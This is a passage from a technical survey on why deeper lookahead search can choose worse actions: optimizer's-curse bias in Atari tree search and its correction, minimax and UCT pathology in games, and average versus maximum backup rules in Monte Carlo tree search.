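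The limit that Sikchi and colleagues proved on a planner's lost return supports this view. If the world model is exact and the search misses nothing, the limit becomes

2γᵈε / (1 − γᵈ)

where d is the depth and ε is the evaluator's largest error at any state. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 198ε for a one-step search, 49ε for four steps and 19ε for ten. But the limit can fall while the actual loss rises, as long as the loss started well below it. The formula also begins at one step, so it can't tell whether a one-step search beats no search at all. As the survey notes, lookahead is guaranteed to improve on a policy if the leaf scores are that policy's true values, but not if they are arbitrary estimates.

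### An experiment with an exact simulator

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of search depth on Atari video games in *Improve Agents without Retraining*. They started with Rainbow agents, which estimate the value of each action from the screen and take the one with the highest estimate. The agents had already trained on 50 million frames and reached superhuman scores. The researchers left the networks unchanged and added search only when the agent chose an action.

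The search examined every action sequence of a given length and scored each leaf with the network's highest action value there. It used an Atari emulator as an exact world model, so only the value estimates could be wrong.

| Game | Actions | Deepest search | Leaves at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 4 | 4 | 256 |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 4 | 1,296 |
| BeamRider | 9 | 3 | 729 |
| Asteroids | 14 | 3 | 2,744 |
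| Frostbite | 18 | 3 | 5,832 |

Each action lasts four frames, so even a search of depth four covers only about a quarter of a second of play.

Across 200 episodes at each depth, plain search often scored lower than the same agent without search, and sometimes no better than random play. The largest drop came at depth one, and Frostbite was the game most affected.

The one-step search also often disagreed with its own agent. The two chose the same action in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite, less than the 25% and 5.6% expected from picking actions at random. Disagreement doesn't always hurt performance, since many moves in Breakout hardly matter while the ball is far from the paddle. But agreement below chance means that something biased the search against the agent's usual action.

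### Why the search moved the wrong way

For example, in one Breakout frame, the ball is dropping and the paddle should move left. The network's action values are highest for left, but the one-step search compares the values of the states that the four actions lead to. The state after "left" has the lowest values of the four, so the search moves right.

Hallak and colleagues trace this to the training data. Late in training, the agent mostly moved left in positions like this one, so the network had little data on what follows the other three moves. Its low value for the state after "left" was correct, because the agent was about to lose the game. Its estimates for the other three states were too high because they stayed closer to a higher average, so the search rejected "left", even though that was the one move whose outcome the network could estimate well.

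To check this beyond a single frame, the researchers measured the Bellman error, the difference between an action's estimated value and its one-step lookahead estimate. The lookahead estimate is the reward plus γ times the highest action value in the next state. Across 200 episodes, the average error was 1.5 times as high for the other actions as for the agent's own choice in Breakout, and twice as high in Frostbite.

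### How the bias grows with depth

Hallak and colleagues turned this explanation into a model. With A actions per state, a search of depth d has Aᵈ leaves. Of these, Aᵈ⁻¹ follow the agent's usual first action, and the rest follow another. In their model, each leaf estimate equals the true value plus independent normal noise, with standard deviation σₒ after the usual action and a larger one, σₑ, after any other.

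The researchers also assume that all paths starting with the usual action have the same total reward and the same true leaf value, and that all other paths share a second pair of values. Searching deeper therefore adds no useful information. The researchers call this a worst case.

Let m(n) be the average of the largest of n standard normal draws, the quantity tabulated earlier for the optimizer's curse. The maximum over the usual branch is too high by σₒ m(Aᵈ⁻¹) on average, and the maximum over the other branches by σₑ m(Aᵈ − Aᵈ⁻¹). Only the difference between these two affects the choice:

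bias gap = σₑ m(Aᵈ − Aᵈ⁻¹) − σₒ m(Aᵈ⁻¹)

For large n, m(n) is roughly √(2 ln n), and ln(Aᵈ) is d ln A. The gap is then approximately

√(2 ln A) × (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2

In deep trees, the bias grows in proportion to √(d ln A), where d is the depth and A is the number of actions, so it rises only with the square root of depth even though the number of leaves rises exponentially. For Breakout's four actions, with σₒ = 1 and σₑ = 1.5 to match the measured ratio of Bellman errors, the exact gap grows as follows.

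| Depth | Leaves after the usual action | Leaves after other actions | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 64 | 192 | 1.75 |

At depth one, the agent's usual action has a single leaf, so taking a maximum doesn't raise its estimate, while the alternatives have three noisy leaves between them. If all four actions were equally good, search would choose the usual one about 20% of the time, close to the 18% measured in Breakout. The same calculation for Frostbite, with 18 actions and twice the noise on the alternatives, gives about 0.5%, while the measured rate is 1.96%. Real actions differ in value, so the close match in Breakout may be a coincidence, but the model explains why search could choose the usual action less often than chance.

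The model explains the Breakout frame less well. It treats estimates as right on average for every leaf, on the grounds that training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. But in the frame, the network overrated all the unfamiliar states, and that error would favour unfamiliar actions even without a maximum over many leaves.

### Does discounting remove the bias?

A plan's score multiplies the leaf estimate by γᵈ, which scales the bias gap by the same factor. Hallak and colleagues argue that γᵈ shrinks faster than √d grows, so the effect of the bias fades with depth. They use this to explain why plain search did worst at depth one.

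The argument holds for very deep trees, but not for the depths in the experiment. The logarithm of γᵈ√d is d ln γ + ½ ln d, which peaks where

d = −1 / (2 ln γ)

With γ at 0.99, a common choice for Atari agents, the product peaks at a depth of about 50. It is 0.99 at depth one, 1.92 at depth four and 4.28 at depth 50, and it doesn't return to its depth-one value until a depth of about 280. The product would shrink between depths one and two only if γ were below 0.71.

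The pattern may instead come from a simplification in the model, which counts a path as familiar if it begins with the agent's usual action, even if every later action is unusual. At depth four in Breakout, only one of the 64 leaves after the usual first action follows the agent's usual choices throughout. The other 63 may be nearly as unfamiliar as the leaves on the other branches. If all the leaves in the example had a standard deviation of 1.5, the bias gap would fall from 1.27 at depth one to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.58 at depths two, three and four. The total overestimate would still grow with depth on both branches, but the agent's usual action would be at less of a disadvantage.

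The other likely reason is the benefit of depth that the model leaves out. A four-step search counts exactly any points scored during those four steps, whereas a one-step search leaves the last three steps to the value function. Discounting contributes little to this benefit, because the leaf estimate still has 96% of its weight at depth four. Depth helps mainly when the extra steps contain rewards or lead to leaves where good and bad moves are easier to tell apart. In Breakout, for example, a deeper search might reach the moment when the paddle hits or misses the ball.

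### Correcting the search

Hallak and colleagues' method, Bellman-Corrected Tree Search (BCTS), lowers the score of every action except the agent's usual one by γᵈ times the estimated bias gap. This is a form of pessimism, which means lowering an option's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. In their model, the correction puts the average scores of the two branches in the right order.

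A larger tree becomes an advantage once the search has removed the average excess. The maximum of many normal draws is higher than the maximum of a few, but it also varies less, so the corrected search can compare branches more reliably. The researchers proved an upper limit on the chance of a wrong choice. If the true values in the Breakout example differ by 1, this limit falls from 65% at depth two to 47% at depth four.

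The correction requires estimates of σₒ and σₑ, which BCTS gets from the Bellman error. It treats an action's original value and its one-step lookahead value as two samples of the same quantity. The sample variance of two numbers is half their squared difference, so a Bellman error of δ implies a standard deviation of δ/√2. With δₒ for the usual action and δₑ for the average of the others, the gap becomes

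√(ln A) × (δₑ√d − δₒ√(d − 1)) − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8

If δₒ is 0.2 and δₑ is 0.3 in Breakout, the formula gives 0.26 at depth four. After discounting, another action has to outscore the usual one by 0.25 before the agent takes it. The formula is an approximation that suits large trees, and at depth one the same values give a correction nearly twice the exact gap.

The Bellman error is convenient because the search has already computed everything needed to calculate it, but it can miss important mistakes. Both estimates come from the same network, so if the network overrates a state and the state that follows it by similar amounts, the Bellman error is small even though both values are wrong. Hallak and colleagues suggest that better measures of uncertainty, such as disagreement among several networks, could improve the method.

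With the correction, scores rose with depth in all five games, and search improved on the original agent even at depth one. BeamRider's score grew about fivefold. Hallak and colleagues attribute that result to depth four, but their plot for the game stops at depth three. Frostbite gained much less, with scores between roughly 10,000 and 13,000. In Asteroids, plain search did just as well as search with the correction.

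The number of actions can't explain why plain search helped in Asteroids but hurt in Frostbite. The researchers suggest that Frostbite suffered most because it has the most actions, but it has 18 to Asteroids' 14, a difference that changes √(2 ln A) by less than 5%. The network's accuracy on unfamiliar states and the information revealed by a few extra steps probably matter more.

The researchers also multiplied the correction by a constant, which they tuned to improve the scores. A constant of zero turns BCTS into plain search, while a very large one makes the agent take its usual action almost every time. Tuning over a wide enough range should therefore do about as well as the better of the two, even if the formula is wrong. A fivefold gain is far more than that, so the search clearly added useful information that the original agent lacked. But because they tuned the constant, the scores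 are weak evidence that the theory predicts the right size of correction.

### Other single-agent searches

Long before the Atari experiment, researchers had found that deeper search could perform worse. *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning* (2013) criticises a common defence of deeper search, that estimates become more accurate as the search gets closer to the goal. In a branching tree, relatively few leaves are closer to the goal than the starting point is. Most of the estimates are therefore still poor, and a larger tree is more likely to contain one that misleads the search.

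In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko looked for this effect in pathfinding. A simulated character searched one to ten moves ahead on maps from a commercial role-playing game. It chose its route using an estimate of the remaining distance, which it revised as it went. In 92.8% of 1,000 problems, at least one of the nine increases in depth made the path longer. Because one was enough for a problem to count, this doesn't mean that deeper search was worse on average. Much of the effect also arose because the character, after searching d moves ahead, normally made all d moves before searching again. When it searched after every move, the share of problems fell to 39.8%.

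Luštrek and Bulitko offer the optimizer's curse in reverse as one explanation. The search picks the option with the lowest score, and the estimates never exceeded the true distance, so a wider search was more likely to pick an estimate that was far too low. To test this, they used estimates that were too high by the same amounts. The share of affected problems fell only to 86.2%, and more problems got worse at four or more of the nine steps. But the paths were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter, so the direction of the error greatly affected performance.

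A deeper search can also make more mistakes when every estimate is equally noisy. In *Pathology in Single-Agent Search*, Luštrek analysed a small tree in which a one-move search chooses wrongly 46.1% of the time and a two-move search 48.6%. The search picks the branch with the lowest estimated cost. The better branch has one good leaf and one much worse leaf, while the slightly inferior branch has two leaves of nearly equal cost. Taking the lower of two noisy estimates reduces a branch's score more when its leaves have similar costs, so the second move of lookahead helps the inferior branch more. When Luštrek lowered the cost of the bad leaf on the better branch, the two-move error rate fell to 42.6%. A planner can therefore favour a first move just because many similar continuations follow it.

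Deeper search can also reduce error. In backgammon, a two-player game, the network in *PureTD* (2026) had an error rate of 0.80 without search, 0.40 with one step and 0.29 with two.

### Training with search from the start

Hallak and colleagues also trained new agents that used search to choose actions throughout training. They added the search to DQN, an earlier Atari agent on which Rainbow builds, and left out the correction. They expected the earlier problem to disappear because, if the search led the agent to an unfamiliar state it had overrated, the resulting experience would enter the training data and could correct the estimate. In the first experiment, the network had stopped learning, so the search could repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

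Every agent trained for two days on the same hardware. A deeper search takes longer for each action, so the agents without search processed about 30 million frames, compared with about one million for those with a four-step search.

| Game | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 | 1,594 |
| Breakout | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 | 327 |
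| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 | 3,600 |
| Space Invaders | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 | 2,162 |
| Video Pinball | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 | 641,235 |

Scores rose steadily with depth in only three of the five games, although the researchers describe a steady rise. The score dipped at depth three in Breakout and at depth four in Video Pinball. But in all five games, the agent with a four-step search beat the one with a one-step search, despite having far less experience. It also beat Rainbow in four games, though Rainbow had no access to the simulator.

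The table also combines two ways of training the value function. Usually, the search chooses the actions, but the training targets use the old value estimates instead of the values computed in the tree. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) proved in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that this can move the estimates further from the optimal values. With γ at 0.99, a four-step search and one-step targets, the largest error can nearly double in one round of training. They instead build the targets from the values the search computed for the states one move ahead. Without noise, and with suitable starting values, the largest error is then multiplied by at most γᵈ each round.

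For each game and depth, Hallak and colleagues reported the higher score from two versions, one trained with the usual targets and one with alternative targets. The same three games improve at every depth with the alternative targets alone, but only Asteroids does with the usual targets. Depth four beats depth one in every game with either version, so choosing the higher score doesn't explain the overall gain.

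The best depth also depends on how much training time is available. Depth four has the highest final score in four of the five games, but the learning curves show that a depth of two or three does better in most games for the same training time. *Policy Gradient with Tree Expansion* (2023) describes the same trade-off in other Atari experiments, where deeper trees left time for fewer training steps.

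These results fit the idea that training on the states a search visits makes value estimates more reliable. They don't isolate that cause, because an agent trained with a four-step search also used four steps of exact lookahead to choose its actions. A direct test would add search of the same depth to agents trained with and without search, and compare their errors on the leaves the search rates highest.

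## Why did deeper search play worse in some games?

In the Atari and pathfinding experiments, a single agent made every choice. In a two-player game such as chess, a search also has to predict the opponent's replies. Minimax search does this by assuming that the opponent plays as well as possible. It starts from the evaluator's scores at the leaves, which it treats as exact, and works back up the tree, taking the highest score on the program's turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

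In the early 1980s, Don Beal and Dana Nau independently found games in which deeper minimax search chose worse moves (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018, *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*). Researchers call this minimax pathology, and use the broader term lookahead pathology for the same effect in any kind of search. This was surprising because chess and checkers programs had reliably improved as faster computers let them search deeper.

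### Errors in a small tree

Zuckerman and colleagues calculate how often a program misjudges its current position when it has two possible moves and looks one move ahead. They assume that every position is either won or lost, and that the program's evaluator mislabels each position with probability e, independently of the others.

| True results of the two moves | What causes a wrong verdict | Error rate | With e = 10% |
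|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | Both labels are wrong | e² | 1% |
| One wins, one loses | Only the winning move has a wrong label | e(1 − e) | 9% |
| Both lose | At least one label is wrong | 1 − (1 − e)² | 19% |

Labelling the position directly would give an error rate of 10%. Looking ahead helps if the program has a winning move. If it has none, looking ahead hurts, because overrating one move is enough to make a lost position look won. On the opponent's turn, underrating one of the resulting positions is enough to make a won position look lost.

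The alternating maximum and minimum don't cancel these errors. Take a game with two moves per turn in which a player who can win always has exactly one winning move. Let w be the error rate for positions that the player to move is winning, and l the rate for positions that the player is losing. One level further up, the rates become

w′ = l(1 − w) and l′ = 1 − (1 − w)²

If the program faces one winning and one losing move and breaks ties at random, it chooses correctly with probability 1 − (w + l)/2. With a 10% error rate at the leaves, deeper search gives these results.

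| Levels searched below each move | Error on won positions | Error on lost positions | Chance of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 27% | 26% | 73% |
| 6 | 38% | 35% | 64% |
| 8 | 48% | 39% | 57% |

Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game has some places where search raises the error, because a game that either player can lose must contain positions where every move loses. But a higher error at one position may do no harm further up the tree. Lim and Lee (2006), in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, used equations from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to follow errors up a tree with two moves per turn and independent results at the leaves. If one player wins nearly every position at a given level, minimax filters out errors whose rate starts below about 38%. When the game is balanced, wins mistaken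 for losses and losses mistaken for wins both become more common further up the tree.

### Pearl's game

The example assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate at every depth, which may seem to bias it against deep search. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, tested a game in which the evaluator gets much better towards the end. Pearl had invented the game to study search efficiency. It starts with a board of squares randomly marked 1 or 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square is left. If that square is a 1, the player who moved last wins.

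Each square has a 38.2% chance of being a 1. With any other probability, the same player would win almost every long game. The evaluator counts the 1s on the remaining board.

Nau calculated how often minimax picks the winning move when one move wins and the other loses. With 15 moves left, a search one move ahead picks it 58.8% of the time, a seven-move search 55.5%, and a thirteen-move search 50.1%, which is about chance. A 14-move search is always right, because the evaluator makes no mistakes that close to the end. The other deeper searches did worse even though they used scores from later in the game, which are far more accurate. With three moves left, a one-move search succeeds 94.7% of the time. Pearl later found that, in games of this type, the evaluator's error has to fall by more than half with each extra level for deeper search not to play worse.

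### Why chess mostly escapes

In Pearl's game, each square is independent of the rest, so two positions reached from the same board can have unrelated values. In chess, a single move usually changes much less, and a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions.

To test whether this matters, Nau kept the rules and the evaluator but changed how the board was filled. Each move in the tree got a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square became a 1 if the values on the path to it added up to more than zero. Neighbouring positions then shared most of their history. With 14 moves left, a one-move search chose correctly 87.7% of the time, and a twelve-move search did so 98.1% of the time.

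The number of available moves also matters. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) simulated both games with seven moves left.

| Game | Moves per turn | Correct at depth 1 | Correct at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent squares | 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| Independent squares | 5 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Related squares | 5 | 96.9% | 99.8% |

Nau also proved that pathology is unavoidable if each turn offers enough moves and the evaluator meets two conditions. It must have some chance of giving any position its highest possible score, and that chance must depend only to a limited extent on the scores of other positions. As the search deepens, all the moves then become increasingly likely to tie at the highest score, so the program has to choose at random.

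A third explanation is that the evaluator has too few different scores to distinguish positions finely. Beal's original model had only wins and losses, with the same error rate at every depth. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) describes a version with real-number values and normally distributed errors, in which the pathology disappears. An even game stays nearly even for a few moves, but positions further down can be clearly won or lost. An error of a given size is less likely to make a clear loss look like a win, so the evaluator makes fewer serious mistakes at greater depth. If the evaluator can give only a few different scores, the pathology returns, because minimax discards the extreme values at each level until only two remain.

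Games also avoid pathology when some lines of play end early. According to *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, an otherwise pathological tree stops being pathological once each position has a high enough chance of ending the game. A checkmate within the search, for example, gives minimax an exact result.

Errors that leaves share can also be harmless, as they were for plans based on the same estimate of an oil field. Zuckerman and colleagues cite experiments on chess endgames with a king and rook against a king, in which deeper search made the scores less accurate but could still improve the choice of move. The evaluator was wrong by similar amounts across the leaves, so their order didn't change.

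*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) studied several of these factors together. In simulated games, pathology was most common with many moves per turn, few distinct scores and weakly related neighbouring positions. It also occurred in real games. In two chess endgames, between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological, although deeper search helped overall. The African board game kalah was pathological throughout when players had enough moves to choose from, but this was a modified version with a fixed length, no bonus turns and the option of moves that do nothing.

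Zuckerman and colleagues tried to stop deeper search from making play worse by tracking an estimated error alongside each score. Their program keeps the direct evaluation of a position if searching below it would give a less reliable one, such as one with an error of 19% instead of 10%. In Pearl's game with a 20% evaluator error, it made over 20% more correct choices than minimax at depth seven. But it has to estimate its own error rates, and it can't skip branches the way fast minimax programs do.

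### Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether MCTS could fail in the same way. They studied its most popular form, UCT, which scores a move by the average result of the simulations that passed through it. To decide which move to simulate next, UCT adds an exploration bonus of

c√(ln n / nₐ)

where n is the number of visits to the position and nₐ is the number to the move. A larger c spreads the simulations more evenly. UCT is guaranteed to find the best move eventually, but this doesn't mean that its choices improve steadily along the way.

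Pearl's game has to be built from the final squares upwards, which limits its size. Nguyen and Ramanujan instead generated games from the first position downwards, so they knew the true winner at every point without searching. In a losing position, every move loses. In a winning position, one randomly chosen move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, no move changes who wins, while at 1, a winning player always has exactly one move that keeps the win.

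To compare this with chess, they sampled positions 10 and 36 turns into games, counting each player's turn separately. At each stage, they used about 20,000 positions from games played at random and about 20,000 from games guided by the strong chess program Stockfish. They treated the winner predicted by a 20-move Stockfish search as the true winner, and defined the critical rate as the share of the alternative moves that reversed that prediction. About 40–50% of positions had a rate above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

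These figures may overstate how unforgiving chess is. The method treats every position as a win for one side, but many chess positions are draws. In a nearly even position, a slightly inferior move can change the sign of Stockfish's score without changing the result of the game.

### Failure with a perfect evaluator

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that, at a critical rate of 1, UCT with a budget of N positions is pathological if

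c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N))

This holds even if the evaluator labels every position correctly. The required value of c is about 330 for 100 positions and 233,000 for 10,000, compared with the textbook value of √2.

With such a large bonus, the averages hardly affect which moves UCT explores, so it fills the tree one level at a time and searches blunders as much as good moves. Suppose each turn offers two moves, the critical rate is 1, and the program has one winning move and one losing move. The table shows the share of positions at each level that are truly won for the program.

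| Turns after the first move | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 |

A search that evaluated each first move just once would have chosen correctly, but UCT averages over all these levels, and most positions are near the bottom. Once the search has filled ten levels, with 1,023 positions for each first move, the two averages differ by only about one percentage point. The winning move still has the slightly higher average whenever a level is complete, but the positions visited on an unfinished level can easily reverse the order.

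With b moves per turn, each level multiplies the difference by 1 − g(1 − 1/b), where g is the critical rate. With five moves per turn, the difference falls below one percentage point after three levels at a critical rate of 1 and after ten levels at a rate of 0.5.

The experiments used more ordinary, imperfect evaluators. Nguyen and Ramanujan collected Stockfish's immediate scores for won and lost chess positions, then drew from those two distributions to score positions in their own games. They generated 500 games for each setting, mostly 50 moves deep, and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 positions. At a critical rate of 1, larger budgets led to worse choices for every number of moves per turn, evaluator and value of c in the main experiment. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per turn and a large c, and at 0.5 it almost vanished.

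With the true values instead, pathology still appeared when exploration was high. UCT showed little or no pathology in Pearl's game, although memory limits kept those games small.

### Two causes of pathology

These results point to two different causes. Minimax favours errors because it takes maxima, which favour leaves that the evaluator overrates, and minima, which favour leaves that it underrates. With correct labels, minimax would choose a winning move at any depth. UCT with extreme exploration averages over moves that no sensible player would make, so it can still choose badly with correct labels.

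| Search that got worse | Main cause | Would a perfect evaluator fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax in Pearl's game | Selecting errors | Yes |
| Plain tree search on Atari | Selecting errors, especially after unfamiliar actions | Yes |
| UCT with extreme exploration | Averaging over bad moves | No |
| UCT with little exploration and a noisy evaluator | Probably evaluator errors combined with averaging | Probably |

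This division only partly covers the pathfinding failures, because the character searched less often when it looked further ahead. Reducing one of these problems can make the other worse, so how a search should combine its leaf scores is a separate design choice.

A real game can have a high critical rate without being pathological. Nguyen and Ramanujan also tested minimax on their games and found pathology particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. Many chess positions exceed that rate by their measure, yet chess programs using minimax play better when they search deeper. One likely reason is that the artificial evaluator draws a fresh score for each position, while a real evaluator tends to make similar errors about similar positions. The artificial evaluator also has the same error distribution at every depth, so it lacks the advantage Luštrek identified, even though its scores are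 finely graded.

Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT is pathological in real applications. They recommend plotting its performance against the search budget in each application before relying on a larger search.

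## Should a tree search back up the average or the maximum?

Minimax gives a position the score of its best continuation. UCT gives it the average score of the simulations that passed through it. The maximum is usually too high because it favours moves the evaluator overrates, while the average is usually too low because it includes moves a good player would reject. The better rule depends on how noisy the scores are and how the search divides its visits among the moves.

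### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero is the best-known program that averages a neural network's scores. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a search that runs in rounds called simulations. Each has four steps:

1. Selection: the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it hasn't scored yet.
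2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network scores the position from −1 to 1 and gives each possible next move a probability.
4. Backup: the program includes the new score in the running average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

During selection, the program takes the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average score so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. A move with an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.5 and 79 visits gets 0.61. Another with an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and 14 visits gets 0.65, so the program tries that one next, despite its lower average.

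Earlier programs had no value network. They scored a new position with a playout, playing random moves to the end of the game and recording the result. A second playout from the same position usually gives a different result, so averaging repeated playouts reduces the noise. A network normally gives a position the same score every time, so its errors can average out only across different positions.

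### One position with five moves

Suppose it is the program's turn and its five moves are truly worth 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The position is worth 0.6, because the program can choose the best move. Suppose also that after ten visits to each move, each estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, independently of the others.

The average of the five estimates has an expected value of 0.50, which is 0.10 too low. The maximum is 0.8 whenever the program overrates the best move, which happens half the time. When the program underrates that move, it usually overrates at least one of the three moves worth 0.5, so the maximum is 0.7. The maximum has an expected value of 0.74, which is 0.14 too high.

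Now suppose the program has made 1,000 visits, mostly to the best move, and that each error shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.

| Visits to the best move | Visits to each other move | Average | Maximum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 900 | 25 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Both rules now give values close to the true one. The maximum is still too high because the estimates for rarely visited moves are off by 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the best move.

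### Measurements from 9×9 Go

In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), Coulom measured both errors with Crazy Stone, a program for Go on a small 9×9 board. Crazy Stone evaluated positions with random playouts, each valued at its final score in points. Coulom searched 1,500 positions from the program's games against itself and recorded the value each backup rule gave as the number of simulations doubled. The table shows the average error in points.

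| Simulations | Average | Maximum | Value of the most-visited move | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | +35.30 | −1.43 |
| 1,024 | −4.86 | +7.91 | +7.41 | +0.13 |
| 8,192 | −0.62 | +1.47 | +1.07 | +0.32 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | +0.07 | −0.02 |

With 128 simulations on an 81-point board, many moves get only one or two playouts, so the maximum is the value of whichever move had the luckiest playouts. By root-mean-square error, which also counts errors that cancel out in an average, the average was more accurate than the maximum up to 32,768 simulations and less accurate from 65,536.

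Coulom's mixed rule combines the average with the value of a single move. When the highest-valued move is also the most visited, the rule gives

(gv + wm) / (g + w)

where g is the number of simulations through that move, v is its value, m is the average over all moves, and w is the weight on the average. On a 9×9 board, w is 162 for the first 1,296 simulations and one eighth of the total after that. A best move with 38 simulations out of 200 therefore gets 19% of the weight. Even a move that receives nearly every simulation gets at most eight ninths, so the average always keeps some influence.

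The mixed rule's final error of −0.02 shows that its estimate hardly changes with further search, but the estimate could still be wrong. Coulom had no exact values to compare with, so he used the mixed rule's own estimate after twice as many simulations as the reference. He had also tuned the rule to predict that later estimate. Any error that remained after the doubling would not appear in the table. This problem matters much less for the 40-point gap between the average and the maximum at 128 simulations.

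The experiment also measured how accurate the values were rather than how good the chosen moves were. A rule that overrates every move by the same amount would score poorly in the table but still choose the correct move.

### Do the network's errors cancel?

Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks, which can represent complex patterns but may also give inaccurate value estimates. They argue that these errors tend to cancel when averaged over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest ones to the root.

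AlphaZero's results fit this explanation but don't test it. It went unbeaten in 100 chess games against Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. But the programs differed in their evaluators and hardware as well as their backup rules, and Silver and colleagues didn't report a match between the two kinds of search using the same network. They also note that older chess programs using MCTS were much weaker than those using alpha-beta, a faster form of minimax that skips branches that can't affect the result. Averaging alone therefore doesn't make a chess program strong.

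The argument depends on how the errors relate to one another. If n leaves have errors with standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 100 leaves reduces the error to 0.1σ if the leaves' errors are independent, but only to 0.51σ if their correlation is 0.25. With that correlation, no number of leaves can bring the error below 0.5σ, because averaging doesn't remove the part of the error that all the leaves share.

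The program then chooses between these averages, so the optimizer's curse occurs again one level up. Suppose a single agent has ten moves, each leading to 100 leaves, and every leaf has the same true value. Errors in the leaf estimates are correlated within a move's subtree but independent between subtrees. The table shows how much the agent overrates its chosen move on average.

| Correlation within a subtree | Backing up averages | Backing up maxima |
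|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15σ | 3.24σ |
| 0.25 | 0.78σ | About 3.1σ |

Averaging still gives a much smaller overestimate than taking the maximum, but the difference falls from a factor of 21 to a factor of 4. The example also favours averaging, because all the leaves are equally good and including every one does no harm.

In practice, the leaves a search averages over aren't a random sample, because the search visits moves with high averages more often. An overrated position raises the average of the moves leading to it, so the search visits them more. Each new visit scores a different position below the overrated one. If those scores are accurate, the average falls and the search tries other moves. But if the network overrates these positions too, the average stays high and the search keeps visiting them. The search therefore corrects an isolated error much more easily than one shared by similar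 positions.

### How the average becomes a maximum

The average at a position weights each move's value by its share of the visits. As the search concentrates on the move that looks best, the average moves toward that move's value.

AlphaZero's selection formula shows roughly how fast the average approaches the best move's value. Once the estimates settle, the formula distributes visits to keep the moves' selection scores about equal. A move that is worse than the best by a clear margin Δ then gets about cP√N/Δ of the N visits. It lowers the average by its share of the visits times Δ, which is about cP/√N, whatever Δ is. If c is 1 and the inferior moves have half the total probability, the average is about 0.018 below the best move's value after 800 simulations and 0.0005 below it after a million.

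The value of a heavily visited position in AlphaZero's tree is therefore nearly the maximum of its moves' estimated values. Averaging matters most lower in the tree, where positions have few visits and their estimates are least reliable. In the previous section, UCT with extreme exploration failed because its visits never concentrated in this way.

### Choosing the move to play

In matches, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, even if another has a higher average value. A move can get a high average from a few lucky scores, but to collect the most visits it usually has to keep scoring well as the search continues.

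In the five-move example with 1,000 visits, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one of the three moves worth 0.5 has a higher estimate than the best move. Choosing the move with the highest estimate would then be a mistake, while choosing the most-visited move would be correct. The example is extreme because its errors take only two values. A real search would also tend to give more visits to a little-visited move with a high estimate, but it might run out of time before those visits showed whether the estimate was justified.

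Visit counts don't protect against an error that persists throughout a subtree, since that error attracts the visits in the first place.

### Rules between the average and the maximum

Several researchers have looked for a better compromise between the average and the maximum. Most of their experiments used playouts or simulated returns instead of a learned evaluator, so the results mainly show how the backup rules handle random noise.

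The power mean goes from the average to the maximum as a single setting, p, increases. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, back up

(Σ (nₐ/n) Qₐᵖ)^(1/p)

where nₐ/n is a move's share of the visits and Qₐ is its estimated value. With p at 1, this is the ordinary average. For the five true values in the earlier example, with equal visits, it gives 0.50 at p = 1, 0.53 at p = 10 and 0.59 at p = 100. The values can't be negative, so a program may have to rescale its rewards first.

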